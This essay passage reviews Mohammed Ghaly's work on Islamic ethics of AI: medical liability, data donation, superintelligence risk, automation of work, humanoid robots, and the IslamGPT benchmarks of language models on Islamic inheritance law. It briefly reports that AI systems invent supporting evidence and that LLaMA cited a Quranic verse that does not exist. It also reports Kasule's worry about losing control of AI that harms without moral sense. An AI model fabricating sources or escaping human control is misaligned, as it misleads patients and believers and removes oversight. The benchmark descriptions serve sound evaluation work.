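Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool that marks a chest scan as clear. She agrees, and the patient's tumour grows untreated for a year. On the traditional view, physicians are accountable for using a tool that may be faulty. Ghaly and colleagues would make accountability depend on the facts of the case.

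If a body such as the US Food and Drug Administration had licensed the tool, liability might fall on that body instead of the radiologist. They base this on corporate liability, a concept the IIFA has endorsed. But under the IIFA rule they describe, each member of a medical team answers for their own mistakes, and a leader who guides the team badly shares liability with the others. A regulator that never saw the patient is very different from a team leader. The handbook's chapter on secular law, *Liability for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2024), considers physicians, hospitals and developers as the main bearers of liability and does not include regulators among them.

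If nobody had licensed the tool and the radiologist did not properly inform the patient, she is liable.

Jurists disagree about whether a physician is liable for injuring a patient with an unlicensed tool she had little expertise with, if the patient knew both facts and consented. Most hold an incompetent physician liable for any injury, whatever the patient agreed to. Some excuse her because they base liability on deceiving the patient, which she did not do. Ghaly and his co-authors suggest a middle position, in which she would not be liable if she decided together with a team and at least a respected minority of the profession would support the decision. They leave open whether using a new tool makes a physician "ignorant" in the jurists' sense.

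They do not say who is accountable if the tool was licensed but the patient did not know about it. The licence suggests that the regulator is accountable, while the breach of the patient's right to information suggests that the radiologist is.

A faulty design may shift liability to the designers, especially if the tool works with little human control. Biased data may shift it to the data scientists. For example, a tool might miss tumours in Qatari patients because its developers trained it only on European scans. The report makes data scientists liable for "unjustified" bias but doesn't define the word, so a team with no access to other scans could argue that its bias was justified.

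Two further cases come from the secular literature that the report reviews. If a health system chose the tool for all its hospitals, the institution that selected and validated it is arguably responsible for an error. A doctor who consults a chatbot that her hospital has not approved is responsible herself.

All these answers depend on finding the cause of the error. This may be impossible because so many people contribute to an AI system, and the patient may then get no compensation. This risk is the main reason to consider collective liability, in which medical teams, institutions and developers share liability. Kasule (2025), in lecture notes on Islamic medical ethics, asks how to divide liability if everyone is liable. Ghaly and colleagues recommend a legal framework for sharing it but do not say how to divide it.

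### Opaque systems and donated data

Many AI systems are "black boxes", meaning nobody can follow how they reach a result. If the radiologist cannot explain why the tool cleared the scan, Ghaly and colleagues do not count this as ignorance, because no other human could explain it. She must still check how well the tool works and tell the patient about its benefits, risks and limits. They also prefer tools that balance accuracy with transparency, since the most accurate systems are often the hardest to understand.

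This is a reasonable way to apply the rule against unknowability in contracts. The patient is paying for a reliable reading of the scan, and he can judge the tool's reliability from its record without knowing how it works. A system that explains itself may not solve the problem. Solaiman warns that AI often invents evidence to support its recommendations, and a patient who relies on an invented explanation has not given informed consent.

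Developers need patient data to build such tools, but genetic data come disproportionately from people of European descent, and many data sets include too few women, older people and rural communities. Ghaly and colleagues propose that patients could donate their data as *sadaqa*, voluntary charity given in hope of God's reward. Muslims may give away valuable possessions, and medical data now have value. Donors could set conditions to prevent uses that violate God's authority over the body.

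Treating data donation as charity could give Muslim patients a reason to share their data that a consent form alone would not. But a person who gives money to charity gives only what is his, while genetic data also reveal something about his relatives. Conditions on a donation are also hard to enforce once a developer has trained a system on the data. Ghaly and his co-authors do not discuss whether a donation still counts as charity if the recipient is a company that sells the resulting product.

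Guidelines for data donation are one of the report's six recommendations. The others are to:

- fund research on Islamic ethics and medical AI, and teach the subject to computer scientists;
- require doctors to disclose their use of AI and how far they relied on it;
- set standards of transparency, which would include stating whether a tool is still new or already standard practice;
- create a legal framework for collective liability;
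- train developers and data scientists in ethics.

### When AI is no longer new

Ghaly and colleagues' recommendation on disclosure is broader than their argument for it. They reason that AI tools are still "emerging" technologies outside standard practice, so patients might not expect them. This was already becoming less true when they wrote. Solaiman cites a 2023 survey that found 65 per cent of US hospitals used AI. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the results of a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women in The Lancet. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it.

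As such tools become routine, patients will expect them, and doctors do not normally announce every standard instrument. Doctors would still have a narrower duty to disclose, because the report also says that disclosure matters most when a tool could affect the outcome of treatment, and a routine tool can do that as much as a new one. A patient may still want to know that only a program examined his scan, even if every hospital works that way.

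Ghaly and his co-authors ask whether a physician who uses AI knows enough about it. If its use becomes routine, physicians who don't use it could also face questions about their competence. Solaiman expects that if AI outperforms doctors, courts will have to decide whether its recommendations should become the standard of care. A radiologist who missed a tumour might then have to explain why she had not used the tool.

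### Superintelligence

While arguing that medicine remains religiously permissible when it uses AI, Ghaly and colleagues remark that Muslim scholars consider fears of an existential threat from artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) "theologically untenable". They cite four works for this claim but give no argument. Two are secular books on advanced AI, by Nick Bostrom and Murray Shanahan, and another is a 2022 computer science review about smart cities. The only fatwa is from the website Islamweb in 2019, and its title is a question about whether it is possible to make a robot that thinks and has awareness.

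A single fatwa cannot show what Muslim scholars in general believe. The question in its title also differs from the one at issue, because a machine could be dangerous without being aware.

The idea may be that God alone decides when humanity ends, which is close to Basalama's argument about genetics at a 1998 symposium. But others there took the atomic bomb as a warning, although God's power covers nuclear weapons too. A believer can trust that God controls the outcome and still hold people responsible for the dangers they create.

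Kasule takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, drawing on *taskhir*, the Quranic teaching that God has made the rest of creation serve human beings. He prays that this will not happen, but he thinks it could and wants to discuss laws that would change or stop unwanted development. Like Ghaly, he holds that a machine has no moral judgement. For him this makes losing control worse, since the machine could do wrong without any sense that it was wrong. A machine that cannot sin can still do harm, so the argument from al-Zarkashi does not remove this danger.

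### From the laboratory to the clinic

In June 2025, Solaiman, Ghaly and four colleagues published a proposal in *npj Digital Medicine* for governing medical AI, which they call the "true lifecycle approach". As Solaiman explains it, regulators should protect patients while researchers develop a system, when its makers seek approval to sell it, and after hospitals start using it. He thinks existing frameworks, such as those of the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Union, deal mostly with the product and too little with the patient's rights.

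Each phase has a model from the Gulf. For development, the Qatari checklist prompts researchers to consider the ethnicity, citizenship and language of the people in their data. For approval, Saudi guidance from 2022 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring a device after they sell it, and advises them to show that it works for the whole population it is meant for. For use in hospitals, Abu Dhabi and Dubai have binding policies. Dubai requires AI systems to have a process for challenging important decisions, and users must report incidents to the health authority.

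In the case of the missed tumour, investigators could look up which patients' data the developers had used to train the tool and whether it had failed before. Dubai's policy also comes closest to answering Kasule's question about dividing liability, because it requires designers, developers, operators and users to agree on who is accountable for the system's results. Such an agreement could favour the party with the best lawyers, but a patient would at least know whom to approach.

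Solaiman acknowledges several weaknesses. Few people have expertise in AI, law, ethics and medicine together, even in rich Gulf states. Another layer of review might add paperwork without making patients safer. The model also suits small, centralised health systems better than the United States or the European Union. Its phases come from different countries, and the Qatari part is voluntary, so the complete system remains a proposal.

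Solaiman bases the approach on principles of medical law and ethics that he calls largely universal, such as informed consent, though he notes that families in the Middle East often take part in giving consent. Ghaly disputes the similar idea of a "common morality" in Western bioethics. Solaiman told BMJ Future Health that Ghaly's perspective is part of how he thinks about governing medical AI. In Solaiman's account of the three phases, Ghaly's influence appears mainly in Qatar's accountability principle, which secular lawyers can accept without sharing al-Zarkashi's reason for it.

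## AI in society: robots, work, language models and the method of joint deliberation

Ghaly's publications on medical AI date from 2024. A year earlier, *What Makes Work “Good” in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Ghaly, 2023) asked which Islamic ideas about work still hold when machines do part of it. Ghaly first presented the article at a workshop in Delft in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

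By then, Gulf governments had published AI strategies with little religious content. Dubai's 2019 guidelines aimed at a global ethics. Qatar's strategy of the same year called for rules rooted in the local context but mentioned Islamic philosophy only in passing. Ghaly instead starts from three ideas he finds across the Islamic disciplines: work is good in itself, a profession must be one that Islam permits, and people must deal well with everyone and everything involved in their work.

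### Work as a good in itself

Theologians taught that God guarantees every creature's provision but that people must go out and earn it, as birds and ants do. Jurists made earning a living a duty for anyone who is able to work and has to support himself or his family. A few early Sufis (Muslim mystics) disagreed because they thought earning a living showed too little trust in God. Al-Muhasibi (d. 857), himself a Sufi, answered that trust is in the heart, so a person who trusts God and works obeys him with heart and body.

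Ghaly concludes that a society should not aim to have machines work while people live idly on the proceeds, even if everyone becomes richer, because people also need work to please God and to give their lives meaning. This argument is a clearer objection to idleness than to an end to paid jobs. The philosophers he cites held that the reward for work need not be money, so someone who lived on income from machines and spent his days caring for the sick would seem to meet their standard.

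Some jobs must stay with humans however well a machine performs them. A robot could memorise the Quran and recite it better than many imams, but it could not lead the prayer, because an imam must be a mukallaf.

Otherwise Ghaly has no objection in principle to AI that assists workers. If software takes over a doctor's routine tasks, she has more time for patients, and her work comes closer to *ihsan*, the Islamic ideal of excellence. He is more worried about AI that replaces workers. Receptionists, shop assistants, proofreaders and couriers would be among the first to lose their jobs, and they would be unlikely to get the new jobs in machine learning. In Islamic ethics, those with less power are entitled to more protection. Ghaly therefore holds that displaced workers are owed financial help for as long as they need it and a way back to meaningful work.

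He still thinks these harms depend on circumstances and do not make the technology itself wrong. His example is printing. In the eighteenth century, Istanbul had between 20,000 and 90,000 scribes who copied books for a living. When printing arrived, they put their writing tools in an empty coffin and marched with it to the graveyard. Some scholars issued fatwas against printing the Quran or religious books in general, but later scholars regarded printing as a blessed practice.

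The story shows that a society can come to accept a technology it feared, but it gives no evidence that anyone looked after the scribes, as Ghaly's own principle requires.

AI can also do much more paid work now than his list of jobs suggests. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard in 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. Skilled workers may therefore need the protection that Ghaly had in mind for couriers and receptionists.

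### Are robots idols?

The second idea, that a profession must be permissible, matters to Muslim engineers who want to build humanoid robots. Several of them put the question to the fatwa website Islamweb, and in fatwas from 2002, 2003, 2009 and 2013 its muftis advised against it. Their argument has two premises:

1. Islam forbids statues of ensouled beings (those to which God has given a soul, meaning humans and animals) unless the statue lacks a part the creature could not live without, such as the head.
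2. A robot in the shape of a human or an animal is like such a statue.

According to the fatwas, engineers should therefore avoid these shapes or, if they really need such a robot, leave out an essential part. Some added that people who build humanoid robots will face the punishment the Prophet foretold for makers of idols.

Ghaly accepts that the first premise was the majority view among premodern jurists, but the muftis left out the other views. Some Hanafi jurists considered such statues merely reprehensible. The Shafi'i jurist al-Istakhri (d. 940) thought the prohibition applied only in the Prophet's time, when people had only recently given up idols. He argued that a permanent prohibition would have to cover statues of everything people admire, since the pre-Islamic Arabs had worshipped trees and stones too. Rashid Rida, who wrote the 1910 fatwa on long pregnancies, also tied the prohibition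 to the danger of idolatry.

The muftis also did not ask whether the reasons for the prohibition still apply. Jurists had reasoned that people might worship the statue and that its maker imitates God, who alone creates beings with souls. Ghaly points out that Muslim countries have many statues of national figures and that their universities teach sculpture, yet there is no sign of Muslims turning to idolatry.

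Against the second premise, he argues that robots and statues belong to different fields and serve different purposes. The robot's closest historical counterpart is the automaton, a machine that carries out a fixed sequence of movements by itself. Automata flourished in Islamic civilisation while most jurists opposed statues. The engineer al-Jazari (d. 1206) built some in human and animal form, including one that helped people wash before prayer.

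Ghaly's best example is Shihab al-Din al-Qarafi (d. 1285), a Maliki jurist who upheld the prohibition of statues. Al-Qarafi described a human-shaped automaton that greeted the sultan at the time of the dawn prayer with the words "May God bless the morning of the Sultan with happiness". He then built a similar one and added a second human figure, a lion and two birds, but he could not make it speak. He also made an animal that walked, turned and whistled. Abd al-Fattah Abu Ghudda, the modern editor of one of his books, rejected the comparison between these devices and statues, and added that a jurist of al-Qarafi's standing would never have made something forbidden.

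Abu Ghudda's second point is circular, since good jurists can make mistakes. Ghaly relies more on the lack of any known controversy about these machines, though he concedes that a firm conclusion would need a thorough search of the premodern legal literature. Al-Qarafi's example still shows that one jurist could forbid statues and build automata without seeing a contradiction.

The worry about imitating God is harder to dismiss than the worry about idolatry, because a robot that walks and talks imitates a living being more closely than a statue does. Yet a 2018 fatwa from Islamweb itself stated that AI poses no challenge to the belief that only God creates ensouled beings. Ghaly expects the concern to return as machines come to resemble humans in thought as well as appearance, and he leaves it unresolved.

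### Tools without souls

The third idea concerns relations at work, which depend on the moral standing of those involved. Islamic law gives ensouled beings special protection, called the "sanctity of the soul" (*hurmat al-ruh*). If a ship is sinking, for instance, the crew must throw valuable goods overboard before any animal. An owner must feed his animals, and some jurists considered this duty stronger than the duty to feed a slave, because an animal cannot complain.

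Ghaly discusses slaves and animals because premodern law treated both as property but gave them rights. He makes clear that he is not defending slavery. He asks whether a robot could belong in this middle category and concludes that it could not, because only God gives souls. Ghaly knows of no authoritative Muslim scholar who has attributed a soul to anything but humans and animals. Jurists discussing farming contracts accepted that a plough might be the most valuable thing in the agreement, but they did not rank it above the ox.

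An AI system is therefore a tool with a market value, which people may buy, lease or give away. It has no dignity that others must respect, and it is not liable for damage.

Ghaly reaches this conclusion without deciding whether a future machine could feel anything, but the conclusion may be hard to separate from that question. He takes his account of the soul from the theologian Ibn al-Qayyim, who described it as a subtle body that flows through the organs like water through a rose and gives them sensation and voluntary movement. If a machine had sensations, this account would suggest that it had a soul. Ghaly would then have to deny the sensations or explain them in some other way.

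He still asks people to treat robots well. The Prophet taught that God has prescribed excellence "on everything", so a virtuous person behaves well towards objects too. A man who smashes a delivery robot damages his own character and wrongs its owner, though not the robot itself. People also become attached to things. Muslim philosophers described a sense of companionship with a tree or a mosque, and some Shafi'i jurists recommended offering condolences to anyone who had suffered a serious loss, even of something without a soul.

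Since a care robot matters to people in ways that a plough does not, Ghaly proposes finer distinctions among things without souls, though he does not work them out. He also wonders whether automation will make old Sufi doubts about work more attractive.

### Scholars and engineers

Ghaly thinks the main fault of the robot fatwas is that the scholars who issued them knew too little about historical change and about robotics. He therefore thinks religious scholars should work with engineers and computer scientists, as they did with biomedical scientists through collective ijtihad.

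His own reply to the fatwas fits this diagnosis only in part. It relies on minority opinions, legal reasoning and the history of automata, all of which a well-read jurist could find without an engineer. No technical fact reverses the ruling here, whereas the biology of sperm cells reversed Muhammad al-Ashqar's ruling on transplanted testicles. Engineers would have more to contribute to the question he leaves open, because somebody has to explain what a machine that imitates thought is doing.

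In September 2024, CILE and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge held an online winter school on AI, religion and culture. Nine researchers spoke over two days, and students presented their work on the last day. Ghaly talked about robots and artificial neural networks, which raise the question of whether *aql*, the intellect that makes a person accountable to God, is still unique to humans. Other speakers covered disinformation, colonialism and state surveillance in the Arab world. CILE (2024) listed philosophy, bioethics, Islamic ethics, gender studies and postcolonial studies among the speakers' fields, but not engineering.

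One talk dealt with automating fatwas, which governments had already begun to do. In 2019 Dubai launched a service designed to answer about two hundred questions on prayer. Mutaz Alkhatib, a colleague of Ghaly's at CILE, argued that AI may help spread rulings but should not replace a trained mufti, who knows the person asking and takes moral responsibility for the answer. The IIFA likewise holds that qualified scholars must vet what AI produces on religious matters, according to *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), a test of language models on Islamic law.

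### IslamGPT and the inheritance tests

Ghaly's closest collaboration with technical researchers is a project to develop "IslamGPT 1.0", an AI system for Arabic Islamic sources. Hamad Bin Khalifa University lists it as running from April 2024 to April 2027, with Ghaly as lead investigator. The team includes Alkhatib and Samer Rashwani, who teach Islamic ethics, and Abdessalam Bouchekif and Emad Mohamed, who work on language technology. In 2025 and 2026 they published a series of tests of how well existing language models perform on Islamic law.

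They began with inheritance because its rules are strict and its answers are numbers. A solver first lists the relatives and removes those whom a closer relative excludes, as a son excludes the dead person's brothers. The solver then gives each remaining heir the fraction the law prescribes and adjusts the fractions if they do not add up to one. Suppose a man leaves a father (1/6), a mother (1/6), a wife (1/8) and four daughters (2/3 together). The shares add up to 27/24, more than the whole estate, so the solver reduces them all in proportion. The wife then receives 3/27, or 1/9, instead of 1/8.

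Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning*, gave seven models 1,000 multiple-choice questions in Arabic, each with six options. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the questions from fatwas on Islamweb, whose fatwas on robots Ghaly had criticised. Four specialists in Islamic studies checked the questions.

| Model | All questions (% correct) | Beginner | Advanced |
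|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 93.4 | 94.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 90.6 | 91.6 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 74.0 | 86.8 | 61.2 |
| LLaMA 3 (Meta) | 48.8 | 57.8 | 39.8 |
| Fanar (Qatar) | 48.1 | 60.4 | 35.8 |
| Mistral Saba (Mistral) | 44.5 | 58.6 | 30.4 |
| ALLaM (Saudi Arabia) | 42.9 | 58.0 | 27.8 |

The two models that reason step by step did best. The models made for Arabic did badly, but they were also small, so the result does not show that training on Arabic is useless.

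Some mistakes were simple. ALLaM correctly gave a wife one eighth of 24,000 but calculated it as 6,000. Fanar gave a mother no share because the dead man had a son, although the Quran gives her a sixth in that case. More seriously for a religious adviser, LLaMA supported an answer with a Quranic verse that does not exist. Even correct answers could rest on bad reasons. The team examined 40 of them and found basic errors in 47 per cent of LLaMA's explanations. Gemini's explanations were generally sound, but it once justified an answer with Shafi'i law when the question was about the Maliki rule.

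Training helped a great deal. The team opened a contest with 22,000 inheritance questions, most of them for training. Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues (2025) reported in *QIAS 2025* that the winners scored 97.2 per cent with a model of only four billion parameters, while the organisers' baseline, Fanar without such training, scored 51.5 per cent.

A multiple-choice score cannot reveal whether the reasoning was valid, so the organisers of QIAS 2026, Ghaly among them, required complete solutions. The data came from Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026), in *MAWARITH*, who assembled 12,500 cases. An existing online calculator solved each case, two specialists added the legal reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the wording uniform. The team scored each solution from 0 to 1 with a weighted sum:

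score = 0.3 × heirs + 0.3 × shares + 0.1 × adjustment + 0.3 × final distribution

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901 on the 500 test cases. None of the five open models scored above 0.437. Their most common mistake was to include relatives who should receive nothing, such as uncles when there was a son. Gemini identified all the heirs correctly in 78.2 per cent of cases, and every other model did so in fewer than 25 per cent. The score treats a share as correct if it is within 0.1 of the true value on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model that gave a wife one sixth instead of one eighth would lose no points.

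*CVPD at QIAS 2026* (Swaileh, Zighem and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry. The team's small open model scored 0.347 on practice cases without help. They then wrote a program that applied the inheritance rules to generate about 100,000 solved cases. For each question, they showed the model the most similar of these cases and checked the form of its answer. This system scored 0.935 on the final test. An ordinary calculator can solve these cases once someone enters the heirs correctly, so a language model is useful mainly because people can describe their family in their own words.

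All of these scores come from models that developers have since surpassed, so they are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026. The same kinds of error may persist after the scores are outdated, especially in small models that institutions can run themselves. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts check 1,000 answers about Islam from a small version of Fanar, and 49.7 per cent contained at least one error.

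Most questions about Islamic ethics do not have a single numerical answer. Ziani (2026) reports an example in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, where Fanar had to name the verse that makes fasting obligatory. Fanar answered 2:185 and the answer key had 2:183, but both verses command the fast.

Legal disagreement makes this harder. In the 2025 test, the models always gave the majority opinion on disputed points and did not mention valid minority views. Ghaly had criticised the robot fatwas for the same omission. But *MAWARITH* uses the majority opinion as its answer key, so training on it does not reward a model for learning minority views.

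The team, which again includes Ghaly, built a broader test in *IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026), its most recent. The 3,465 questions are drawn from 35 works in seven fields, including Sufism, which was missing from Ghaly's volume on the genome. AI drafted candidate questions, and specialists selected, corrected and approved them. The test includes 772 open questions with neither answer options nor a source passage. The works on jurisprudence are mostly Shafi'i, and Gaben and colleagues do not claim to cover every school.

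### Three forms of collaboration

IslamGPT brings scholars and technical researchers together more closely than the medical AI report did, but for a different purpose than the genomics meetings.

| | Genomics meetings, 1993–2013 | Medical AI report, 2024 | IslamGPT, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Jurists, doctors and scientists | Ghaly and Maha El Akoum as authors; four specialists as commentators | Scholars of Islam and language-technology researchers |
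| Religious contribution | Scripture, legal argument and rulings | Classical fiqh and earlier debates at the IOMS and IIFA | Source books, questions, model answers and analysis of errors |
| Technical contribution | Facts about genes and, at the IOMS, part of the drafting | Published research and comments on the draft | Test design, software and scoring |
| Result | Non-binding recommendations | A policy report | Data sets, tests and code |

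At the genomics meetings, scientists supplied the facts and jurists applied the law to them. In the IslamGPT tests, the scholars supply the facts, which are what Islamic law already holds, and the technical researchers use them to evaluate a language model. Because jurists settled the rules of inheritance centuries ago, the tests are joint work but not collective ijtihad. Deciding whether an engineer may build a humanoid robot does require ijtihad, but Ghaly answered that question alone in his 2023 article.

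The tests contain some judgements about religion, because somebody had to choose the books, decide which opinion counts as correct and set how much each step of a solution is worth. These choices can influence systems outside the project, because other developers use the questions to measure their own models. For example, the Arabic language model *Jais 3* (2026) was tested on 1,000 of the team's inheritance questions and 700 on general Islamic knowledge.
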